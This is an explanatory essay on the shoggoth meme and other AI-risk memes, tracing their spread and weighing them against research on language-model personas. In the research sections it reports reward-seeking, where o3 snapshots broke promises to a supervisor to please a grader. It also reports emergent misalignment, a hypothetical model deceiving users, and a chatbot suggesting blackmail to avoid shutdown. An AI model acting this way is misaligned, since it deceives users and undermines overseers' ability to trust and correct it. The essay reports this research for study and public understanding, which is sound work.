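# Memes and internet culture as a medium for communicating AI risk

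## Where the shoggoth meme came from and how it spread

An internet meme is an image, phrase or format that people copy, alter and pass on online. People who worry about artificial intelligence have used memes, jokes and short videos to explain its dangers to outsiders. Their gravest worry is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The best known of these memes shows a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as a tentacled monster holding up a small smiley-face mask. The monster is a shoggoth, from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. People disagree about whether such material helps the public understand AI risk or trivialises it.

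The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for units of culture, such as tunes and catchphrases, that spread from person to person by imitation. *Memes in a Digital World* (Shifman, 2013) adapted the idea to online life, defining an internet meme as a group of items whose makers knew of each other's versions. By this definition, a widely viewed picture becomes a meme only when people start reworking it. They can copy or change its content (the ideas in it), its form (what it looks like) or its stance (the poster's attitude towards the picture and its audience). Stance matters for the shoggoth because people with opposite views of AI have posted much the same monster.

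### Base models and RLHF

The drawing makes little sense without some idea of how companies build chatbots. Developers first train a model only to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model continues text, and it answers a question only when an answer is the likely continuation.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, the governor of Florida and John McCain, then produced notes on plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, replied in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and served from January 2001 to January 2009.

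Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. One form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made ChatGPT a success. Lambert describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first train the base model on carefully chosen examples of questions and good answers, still by next-word prediction, until it replies in the manner of an assistant. They then collect people's judgements about which of several answers is better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores the quality of any answer with a single number. The assistant then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's internal settings so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. This last step repeats until performance levels off. The assistant becomes warm and polite without anyone writing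 rules for it, because raters preferred warm and polite answers.

The shoggoth drawing dates from the months when RLHF got nearly all the attention. RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. A newer part rewards models for answers a program can check, as in mathematics, and developers devote a growing share of their computing power to it.

### The drawing of December 2022

On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, the Twitter user @lovetheusers wrote that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and so had modified it to be understandable. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude black-and-white drawing made in Microsoft Paint. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, records the exchange.

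Two creatures stand side by side, each a mass of tentacles and eyes. Above the left one is the label "GPT-3". Above the right one is "GPT-3 + RLHF", and on one of its tentacles sits a small, round, smiling mask. Nothing else differs between them. The body stands for the base model and the mask for the friendly manner that RLHF produces. The whole argument of the picture lies in the matching bodies: training changed the part that faces the user and left the rest alone. (Researchers dispute whether that is technically right.)

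Lovecraft described shoggoths in detail in *At the Mountains of Madness*, a novella he wrote in 1931 that a pulp magazine published in 1936. In the story, explorers in Antarctica find a dead city where an alien species, the Elder Things, recorded its history on the walls. The Elder Things had bred shoggoths as slaves. Shoggoths were shapeless masses that could grow whatever limbs or organs a task required. In time some shoggoths developed minds of their own and rebelled against their makers.

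Other details of the story suit a language model at least as well as the revolt does. Hedonic Escalator's *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on the novella, points out that shoggoths took their orders in language, though what language meant to them is unclear. The survivors in the ruins have "no voice save the imitated accents of their bygone masters". But the essay also reports that @TetraspaceWest chose the shoggoth for a plainer reason, as a recognisable visual shorthand for something inhuman and incomprehensible. On that account the rebellion was incidental to the choice, and only viewers who know Lovecraft will see a servant that may one day turn on its makers.

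### From password to teaching diagram

The fullest history of the meme is *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a November 2024 study by the sociologist Valentin Goujon and Donato Ricci. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that paired "shoggoth" with terms such as "AI" or "RLHF". They collected 2,520 posts and kept 1,271 after cleaning the data. These posts dated from February 2014 to January 2024 and included 630 images. Goujon and Ricci grouped the images by visual similarity and also read press articles, blogs and forum threads.

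The earliest link between shoggoths and AI that Goujon and Ricci found is a joke from 2015. That June, an anonymous Reddit user posted a picture that Google researchers had made with a neural network. It showed a slug-like blend of several animals with far too many eyes, and in one of nearly 190 comments, someone asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. Google released the tool, DeepDream, in July, and people began using the phrase "DeepDream Shoggoth". The joke was about how the picture looked, and for the next seven years posts that linked shoggoths to AI were mostly similar, with people using newer image generators to make better monsters. @TetraspaceWest's drawing was the first example they found that used the shoggoth to represent the model itself. Goujon and Ricci give no indication that the 2015 joke inspired the drawing, and the outline of its body comes from a creature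 in the webcomic *Homestuck*.

The drawing got modest attention at first, with 621 likes after more than two months, according to Know Your Meme. In mid-January 2023 the user @repligate, also known as Janus, reposted it with a speech bubble in which the masked creature attributes its behaviour to its creators' programming. Four months earlier, Janus had published an influential essay arguing that a base model is a simulator, which can produce any character's words without being any of those characters.

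Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, connected the essay to the drawing on 26 January in *Janus' Simulators*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Its first two headings are "The Maskless Shoggoth On The Left" and "The Masked Shoggoth On The Right". Alexander explains without mathematics that GPT-3 completes text, and will play George Washington or Darth Vader if the text calls for it. Human raters then reward it for good answers and punish it for bad ones until it plays only one character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". Researchers call such a character a persona. To mark the post, @TetraspaceWest released a coloured version of the drawing, and its greenish body and acid-yellow smile became the standard look.

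On 5 February 2023, the user @anthrupad posted the version that most people have since copied. This drawing is far more elaborate and has three arrows. One points to the monster's huge mouth and is labelled as unsupervised learning, the text prediction that produces a base model. Another points to a small pink human face growing out of the monster's body. The face stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. The last points to a yellow smiley, labelled RLHF, with the words "cherry on top".

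Goujon and Ricci base their main distinction on the contrast between the early drawings and the labelled one. The early drawings worked chiefly as signs of belonging. To get the joke, a viewer had to know what GPT-3 was, what RLHF stood for and what a shoggoth was, and it helped to have seen the post that @TetraspaceWest was answering. Goujon and Ricci call the drawing a shibboleth, a password by which members of a group recognise each other, and they found that fans soon put the creature on stickers, mugs, clothing and soft toys. The labelled drawing works as a teaching diagram. Each part of the body represents a stage of training, and the relative sizes are also informative, with the maw much larger than the face and the smiley smaller still. A newcomer may not know the terms but can look them up, because they are written on the drawing.

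In early March 2023, Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board, posted a thread explaining @anthrupad's drawing. She began by addressing people who had seen "this tentacle monster hanging around" and wondered what it had to do with ChatGPT, then explained the three stages. She ended with the source of the cherry. In 2016, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had compared machine learning to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. The thread drew nearly 700,000 views, about ten times what Know Your Meme recorded for the original drawing.

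LeCun (2023), a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, shared the labelled version of the meme with the words "Nice explanation". His endorsement suggests that a person can accept this version as an account of how companies train chatbots without drawing any conclusion about danger.

### One monster, several messages

The meme's biggest single burst of attention had come a little earlier, on 22 February 2023, when Elon Musk posted a computer-generated picture of a greenish monster. The caption began "As an AI language model, I have been trained to generate responses" and continued with a promise of helpful, informative and objective answers, in the tone chatbots use when they decline a request. The post did not explain the stages of training. It had 72,000 likes, more than a hundred times the original's total, before Musk deleted it.

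Musk's picture and caption fit two readings, and people could have liked the post for either. In one, AI is a dangerous, alien system whose makers have taught it to sound harmless. In the other, it is a capable model that its makers have restricted, and the restrictions are more objectionable than the model itself. Soon afterwards, reports appeared that Musk was recruiting a team to build a less "woke" rival to ChatGPT, which makes the second reading at least as likely as the first. In Shifman's terms, the meme's form stayed the same, but its stance was open to interpretation.

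Commenters on Know Your Meme's entry are divided in the same way. In the top-rated comment, a user complains that popular chatbots are too restricted to be enjoyable. In another well-rated comment, a user insists that the meme is an entirely unironic attempt to describe these systems, and that humanity is not on track to survive them. The entry describes the mask as hiding the true powers of AI tools so that companies can sell them to the public, which is compatible with both views.

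Other users changed the meme further. An account in favour of faster AI development used it to mock people worried about AI, asking whether the real shoggoth was "the doomers we made along the way". A "Shoggoth GF" series, which Goujon and Ricci read as misogynist, portrayed the shoggoth as a manipulative girlfriend.

Kevin Roose of The New York Times brought the meme to general readers on 30 May 2023, in an article whose headline described an "octopus-like creature" as the symbol of the state of AI. Farrell and Shalizi recount in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told Roose it wanted to be "free" and "alive", and that a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth".

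The article also includes the creator's explanation, which O'Toole (2024) quotes in *Meme in AI*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. @TetraspaceWest told Roose that the shoggoth stands for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand". Roose reported that the comparison did not necessarily imply that a language model was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable. Many viewers have found a much stronger claim in the picture. O'Toole's own interpretation, in the same message, is that AI systems are indifferent to human needs and that the mask lets them pretend to care.

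Most writers who took up the image after Roose used it for their own purposes. In an essay that The Economist ran in June 2023, Farrell and Shalizi used the monster to argue that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. The novelist Bruce Sterling, in an essay quoted in the forum post *Folk stories are never facts*, interpreted the mask as packaging. He argued that nobody can untangle the raw network, so "the money is in making a cute mask for the Shoggoth". In *The Octopus Is Back*, an essay on the image's imperial past, the historian Burton (2024) saw the monster as a stealthy, fast octopus whose tentacles let it master vast territories. Sterling's reading has only a loose connection to RLHF, and Burton's has almost none.

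### The meme in 2025 and 2026

The number of posts Goujon and Ricci counted rose steeply from February 2023 and then fell, with a brief recovery when Roose's article appeared. The image was still in use in 2025, when the literary magazine The American Scholar published *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay partly about how to make writing more noticeable to chatbots.

The shoggoth meme has become a fixture among specialists. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a bonus lecture for an online course on post-training, Lambert calls the story "necessary lore" and shows shoggoth stickers from a party at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Post-training course*, pitches the material at roughly the level of a beginning master's or doctoral student, so here the meme serves as both a badge and a diagram for the same audience. Lambert's view in the lecture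 is that the meme is in many ways stronger than ever, but is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models.

By October 2026, variants of the shoggoth meme had spread to programming tools. Accidental Intelligence's *Apocalypse Mascots* is a satirical plug-in by Joseph Bianchi for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent. It puts a small black blob named Yoggy above the line where the user types. Yoggy grows eyes when the agent reads files and hands when it edits them, and changes again when the agent reaches the web, other applications or copies of itself. Throughout, it holds up the smiley that "the doomers drew on it in 2022". Bianchi mocks both the companies that give their agents cuddly mascots and the people who advertise their estimate of the chance of AI doom while keeping the app open in the next tab. Still, users may learn something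 from Yoggy that they could not from the 2022 drawing, because its body parts correspond to the access they have actually given the agent.

All this makes it unusually easy to trace who posted which version of the shoggoth and when, but the record has gaps. Goujon and Ricci's search depended on the word "shoggoth", which Musk's caption did not contain, and people who saw a picture and scrolled on appear only in view counts. Toner's thread had nearly 700,000 views, which could mean that several hundred thousand people can now name three stages of training, or far fewer.

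Few written reactions to the meme exist, and they come from people who had a reason to write. One is by a pulp fiction blogger who first saw the meme on 8 November 2025, almost three years after it was drawn, through the American Scholar essay. In *Shoggoths with Smiley Faces* (Tellers of Weird Tales, 2025), the blogger takes the shoggoth to represent artificial intelligence in general and its smile to be an assurance that AI means no harm. The blogger, a reader of Lovecraft, saw the irony at once but was baffled that some people seemed to be looking forward to the creature's arrival, when "you're supposed to run away from shoggoths".

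## Does the drawing fit what is known about language models?

A viewer can take three claims from the shoggoth drawing: that the base model is unlike a human mind, that post-training changes only its surface, and that something with aims of its own sits behind the mask. Any of these can be true without the others. A machine could be very strange but have no aims, and then the mask would hide nothing that could turn on anyone, so most of the argument since 2022 has been about the third claim.

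### A strange machine full of human text

The first claim is the easiest to defend. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts that these networks are very different from brains and that their training is quite unlike evolution or human learning. In one odd example from the essay, Claude Opus 4.6 received a one-line request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. It continued with brackets and settings from a programming notebook instead of a poem, apparently because the request looked like a line in such a file.

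But a base model learns mostly from human writing. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to keep track of what each knows and wants. Janus's 2022 essay "Simulators" started from this point. The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes where the simulator picture might lead. The model would be "a simulator rather than a mind", and its characters would be too fleeting and shallow to count as individuals either.

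How human-like the result seems depends on taste as much as evidence. Marks and colleagues call AI assistants "astonishingly human-like". In the forum discussion of the persona selection model, one commenter thought this was overstated, and would bet that a model trained on an alien civilisation's text would resemble our models more than our models resemble us. The commenter pointed out that a model, unlike a human programmer, can write a whole file of code in one pass without getting bored, then start its next session with no memory except its notes.

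### Masks all the way down

In March 2023, LessWrong user Robert_AIZI questioned the third claim in a post titled *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* Robert_AIZI agreed that the meme was an improvement on taking the friendly character at face value, but compared the search for the model's true identity to a shell game in which the scammer has already palmed the ball, so that every guess is wrong. The post accepted that a model could play a shoggoth, but asked why that role would be any more real than the helpful assistant. Robert_AIZI proposed thinking of a language model as a giant pile of masks, some good and some bad, none of them the true one.

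Several people replied that something must compute the masks. One commenter used "shoggoth" for the process that predicts the next token (the word or word fragment a model produces at each step). Anyone who wants to observe that process should look at the probabilities it assigns, because the text on the screen is not its own speech. In this sense every language model contains a shoggoth, though it need not be a coherent agent. The same commenter doubted that current models were mind-like enough to have goals.

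Robert_AIZI answered with a thought experiment about a very capable model that acts as a benevolent ruler whenever the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, and turns the world into paperclips whenever the number is odd. Any goal we attribute to the underlying model that is broad enough to cover both behaviors would be useless for judging whether the model is safe.

Much of the disagreement came from two meanings of "goal", which another commenter distinguished. In the weak sense, a model has the goal of predicting text if its workings have that effect. In the strong sense, it represents some outcome internally and makes decisions by comparing that outcome with what it perceives. The meme is frightening only if the strong sense applies. One commenter expected it eventually would, because the process that picks the characters must be at least as capable as the cleverest of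 them, and in a generally intelligent model that process's habits would amount to goals. Robert_AIZI asked for evidence, and the commenter conceded that there was nothing decisive. Someone else thought the image simply spread well and contained no particular insight.

### Three places where the aims could be

Marks and colleagues give the fullest recent treatment of the question. Their persona selection model is close to Scott Alexander's 2023 account. It holds that a language model can simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is old, but they add a careful account of how it could be incomplete. They ask whether the system's behaviour would ever still surprise researchers who understood the Assistant perfectly.

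The drawing would fit if the masked-shoggoth view is right. On that view, the language model has aims of its own, possibly inscrutable ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. One comparison is to an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character call for higher pay for actors, except that the model does not have a human psychology. If so, studying the Assistant character will never be enough to understand the model, which could stop playing the Assistant altogether in a situation far from anything in training.

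The operating-system view is the opposite. It treats the model as a simulation engine and the Assistant as a person inside the simulation. Any goals belong to the Assistant, and the engine controls the Assistant no more than the laws of physics control people. If this is right, making an AI assistant safe means giving one character good intentions. The model should also show no sign of independent goals when it writes anything other than the Assistant's lines.

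The router view lies between these. It holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. In one hypothetical example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. The system then deceives its users, although neither character ever lies. If the router view is right, the model's behaviour will always look like some character's but serve an aim that no character has. That aim should be easy to guess from the training, and it may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

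### The coin-flip test

One experiment that Marks and colleagues describe seems at first to decide between these views. They wrote a message in a user's voice that asked for one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the task was to work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, which is among Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite kinds of task. If it landed tails, the task was to write a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible, which is among its least favourite. The message stopped just before the result of the toss, and the model had to continue it.

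The model was completing the user's words, so the Assistant's likes and dislikes should have had no bearing on the coin. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails about equal odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference held up across 50 versions that paired five liked tasks with five disliked ones and swapped which side of the coin stood for which. The base model from which Anthropic built Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near 50%.

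This rules out little beyond the strictest operating-system view, on which the finished model is still purely a predictor. On the shoggoth view, the model itself may have taken on preferences that match the Assistant's. On a looser operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. Or the model may have learned to tell stories in which events go the Assistant's way. All three explanations predict that the coin will tend to favor the Assistant, and the authors conclude that their observations give little evidence either way.

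The result counts against the more lurid versions of the meme, because the preference it revealed was for dice over mass poisoning. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of models playing characters in simulated stories, found something similar. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When her description called for force, the model playing her made a more cautious choice, and it made the same choice with her description removed. So there can be a steady disposition behind a mask, and in these cases it was milder than the character.

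### How deep post-training goes

The coin-flip result also counts against the second claim. The original drawing gives both models the same body, but the base model favored neither heads nor tails, while the finished model favored one. Post-training had changed how the model continues text well outside the conversations it was meant to improve.

The change from post-training is still small in quantity. Marks and colleagues cite work that found that under 1% of internal features, the patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts, were specific to the post-trained model. They also cite a finding that the internal direction marking the Assistant already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

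But a small change can matter a lot. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers let the base model write the solutions and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. That recovered 90.5% of the improvement. In one competition problem, the base model missed that two families of solutions overlapped, while the trained model checked for overlap. The huge maw and tiny smiley in @anthrupad's drawing are about right as a picture of how much training changes, but they are a poor guide to how much the change matters.

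Researchers have not settled whether post-training can teach a model anything really new. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

### What more reinforcement learning could add

Whether the third claim is true may also change with time. Programs that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples, became superhuman at pursuing a goal. They had no human characters to borrow from, so Marks and colleagues consider their agency necessarily shoggoth-like. Language models begin with a large stock of characters, and reusing one is easier than building an agent from nothing. Marks and colleagues expect this to become less true as reinforcement learning grows, but they saw no clear weakening during 2025, when post-training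 expanded greatly.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence since then. The paper studies snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In such training, an automated grader scores the model's answers to decide what is rewarded. The paper tests whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed the grader would reward. Because these usually coincide, the researchers trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents that put them in conflict. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

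A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning had made the model's behavior depend more on what it believed would score well. This is close to the strong sense of "goal" from the 2023 debate, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader.

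The finding may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may not have been varied enough. Chasing the grader's approval works in many different tasks, and in the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes this strategy more likely to win out.

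Two groups have since tried to make such arguments more rigorous. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait can spread because answers that show it earn more reward, even if nobody meant to reward the trait.

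It is unclear whether a reward-seeking o3 counts as a shoggoth. It has something like an aim that its developers did not choose, but the aim is mundane and anybody could guess it from the training, which sounds more like the router than the monster. It could also be a character, a kind of cynical exam-taker. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had looked at o3's reasoning late in training rejected the label "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and preferred "we can't tell what it is".

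The drawing cannot show a further possibility, that the mask itself changes rather than coming off. A commenter on the persona selection model argued that heavy reinforcement learning will gradually distort the Assistant until it resembles nobody in the training text and the distinction between character and model breaks down.

### One finding, two readings

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

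In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an opinion piece on the subject headlined "The Monster Inside ChatGPT". It presented the misbehaviour as the shoggoth showing through after a little careless training had dislodged the mask.

Marks and colleagues interpret the same finding as a change in the model's character. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, and may well be malicious. On this reading, training on such code shifts the model towards a malicious character, which also affects what it says about dictators. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this reading: when they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The stated purpose should hardly have mattered if bad code simply wore the mask away.

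Later work suggests that the villain may be a stock character from human writing rather than an alien breaking through. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified internal features that drive the effect in four open models. By adjusting single features, they could make well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, or bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features and found stories about villains and domination.

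The persona account has problems too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked a persona-related part of one mid-sized model's activity during training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the narrow behaviour the training was supposed to teach disappeared too. When Nadaf compared the two kinds of code, the versions trained on the "security course" framing misbehaved at least as often as the others, so the control result may not hold for every model. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some models produce harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned, which is hard to reconcile with one consistent bad character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's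 ability to keep any character stable.

A commenter on the persona selection model raised a more general objection, that the theory explains results only after they are in. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the language model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, the commenter suggested, believers in personas would have claimed that as a success too. A co-author replied that the security flaws in the training examples were too blatant and gratuitous to pass for ordinary carelessness. That is a fair answer about this experiment, but the theory would be more convincing if its supporters made predictions in advance.

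### Monsters older than computers

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi use the image of the monster without the idea that it will revolt. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), an extended version of their Economist essay, starts from Shalizi's 2012 argument that the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses us, had already happened. He placed it about two centuries ago, when industrial society came to depend on markets and bureaucracies. Before then, people mostly traded with and answered to people they knew, an arrangement they could understand but that could not run a complex society. Markets and bureaucracies could, because they process more knowledge than any one person can hold. They have no human-like purpose, yet they expand relentlessly.

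Farrell sees language models as the newest and smallest of these systems. They condense more human writing than any individual mind could take in. The result is inhuman, yet made entirely of what people have said and written. This account explains the first claim better than the meme does, because it shows how something can be both alien and familiar. It also doesn't require a hidden schemer, just as people can have good reasons to worry about markets without suspecting them of a secret plan.

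The comparison is less useful for predicting how a particular model will behave. Farrell was writing in June 2023 about systems that mostly answered questions, and only an experiment can show whether a model will break a promise to get a better score. Still, o3's behavior with its grader is reasonably similar to that of an office that meets its targets at the expense of its purpose.

### What a newcomer is likely to get wrong

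The strangeness of the body fits what is known about language models, as long as the viewer takes it to be about how the machine works. The drawing is wrong, however, to show the body as untouched. The hidden agent it implies is unproven and hard to prove. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that a model may deceive to pursue an objective that came entirely from its training or its instructions, and reports no known experiment that uses deceptive behaviour to establish that a model has agency of its own.

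The evidence on personas suggests, if anything, that the smile is closer to the model's real self than the monster is. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that to the extent a post-trained model has a self, it is the Assistant. When a chatbot says something monstrous, it has more likely slipped into another role than revealed its true nature. Someone who sees the drawing without this background will probably assume instead that the monster is real and the smile is fake. There is also no creature waiting between messages, since, as a commenter pointed out in the 2023 debate, nothing runs from the end of one reply until the user sends the next message.

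The drawing makes a less obvious mistake in showing the threat as present from the start and hidden by training. The base model in the coin-flip test had no preference to hide, and o3 became more focused on satisfying its grader as training went on. A viewer who has learned to fear the body and see training as a thin layer of politeness would not think to ask what the model learns from training.

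## What communicators say for and against memes

In a 2023 discussion of Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, a member of a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) praised the shoggoth drawing as a model of science communication. The commenter wrote that the drawing was simple and made an important point, that a friendly chatbot is alien underneath and nobody understands how it works. The commenter added that people had remixed it thousands of times without losing that point, and that it evoked the right feeling, a worry that leads viewers to ask what can be done.

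The claim about remixing is the weakest. Someone replied that Elon Musk may have shared his shoggoth for quite different reasons.

Victor Li and other enthusiasts have since compiled the AI Safety Memes Wiki, mostly from the work of one account, AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes. ("Notkilleveryoneism" is a joking name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.) AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions about AI risk, adopted the collection, and anyone can propose additions. The wiki's promoters say only that memes "at their best" make key points easy to remember and share. A reader puzzled by a joke on a site like this can find the explanation nearby, which is rarely true on social media.

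*Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok* argues that too few people make such videos, and reports that daily clips on TikTok and YouTube reached more than a million people in two weeks. Memes look much more useful for informing voters than for recruiting researchers. One commenter was unsure how to weigh 10,000 people who know enough about AI safety to consider it when voting against one extra person working on it full time, but thought the two might be of similar value.

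### Jokes taken as jokes, and jokes taken as real

In a comment on Know Your Meme's entry for the shoggoth, Jim Babcock, who posts as jimrandomh, worried that the picture would not frighten most lay readers. Babcock predicted that they would take it as a joke that ordinary people use to express unease about a strange new technology, and would assume that the professionals who build these systems understand them and see no monster. Babcock first warned that anyone who had come for light-hearted memes might prefer to skip the comment, then described researchers losing a race against AI companies to keep the companies' systems under control.

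On this account, the harm comes from not knowing that some experts mean the picture seriously, not from laughing at it. A sentence of context could fix that. Babcock's comment supplied several, with links to further reading, but people usually repost the picture without the comments.

Satire can fail in the other direction. In the autumn of 2025, billboards for a company called Replacement.AI appeared in New York and San Francisco. One advertised an AI that does your daughter's homework, reads her bedtime stories, romances her and makes deepfakes of her, and claimed that all of this was legal. Another thanked artists for donating their life's work, according to SFist's *Fake Satirical Startup Replacement AI Puts Up Haunting Billboards In SF's Castro* (2025). The campaign also promoted a children's chatbot named HUMBERT, an allusion to the narrator of *Lolita*, according to Hoodline (2025).

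Many people missed the hints. Futurism told its readers not to be outraged because the company was a joke. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* quotes a Reddit user who complained, "Nobody recognizes this is satire." The mistake was understandable. Genuine start-ups advertise in much the same terms along the highway into San Francisco, and one of the most alarming lines on the company's website was a real quotation from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that AI will probably lead to the end of the world but that there will be great companies in the meantime.

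It is not certain who made the campaign. A self-described unpaid intern who spoke for it to the television station KRON4 gave the name Chase Hardin. The communications director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, has the same name. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a long-standing critic of the institute, treated the connection as settled and accused it of "rebranding as concerned citizens". One person in the thread asked whether the company was real. Another said it was hard to trust satire from the institute because its serious statements also sounded like satire.

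Someone fooled by the billboards would come away angry at AI companies, because the billboards dealt with children, artists and jobs, subjects the audience was already uneasy about. That anger may have suited whoever paid for the billboards. By contrast, someone who takes the shoggoth for a joke gets nothing from it.

### The paperclip problem

A viewer can take a meme seriously and still learn the wrong lesson. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) first uses it to show that a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, need not have human motives. Its only goal could be something as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, well-meaning programmers make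 a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

In 2017 Frank Lantz, of New York University, turned the paperclip maximizer thought experiment into a browser game, *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is the AI. At first each click makes one paperclip. Sales then pay for machines that make them automatically, and the game ends when all the matter in the universe has become paperclips. The game gives players a feel for how one goal can crowd out everything else, but it doesn't cover how a real AI might acquire such a goal, because the player has it from the start.

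Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has complained that the popular story, in which somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well, gets his point wrong. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where many of these arguments take place, gives the lesson Yudkowsky says he intended, which is that people try to give the AI one goal and its internal workings settle on another that looks senseless to us. Specialists call the first problem outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment. Better wording could fix a badly worded order, but it is no protection if training can produce a goal that nobody asked for. The entry's new title replaces paperclips with tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody would ask an AI to make.

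The confusion is not entirely the public's fault, because Bostrom's second passage, in which programmers design the wrong goal, is fairly close to the popular story. LessWrong credits Yudkowsky with first mentioning the paperclip image, on a mailing list, so he and Bostrom may have drawn different lessons from it. The popular version also leaves out a larger point. Bostrom concluded in his paper that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence with great care but "as soon as possible", whereas the paperclip image is now also used by people who want AI development to stop.

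Some LessWrong users defend the simple paperclip story. One said that paperclips and squiggles are now separate ideas, and that their shared origin gives the older meaning no special authority. Another agreed and called the paperclip story good teaching material for beginners, even though nobody expects it to literally come true. Someone else thought the problem was repeating a single example, because several metaphors would each mislead in a different way and a listener could work out what they had in common. That is a decent argument for using many memes instead of one famous one.

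Changing a single word in a title can also shift a video's emphasis. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video drew 10 million views, as he recounts in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

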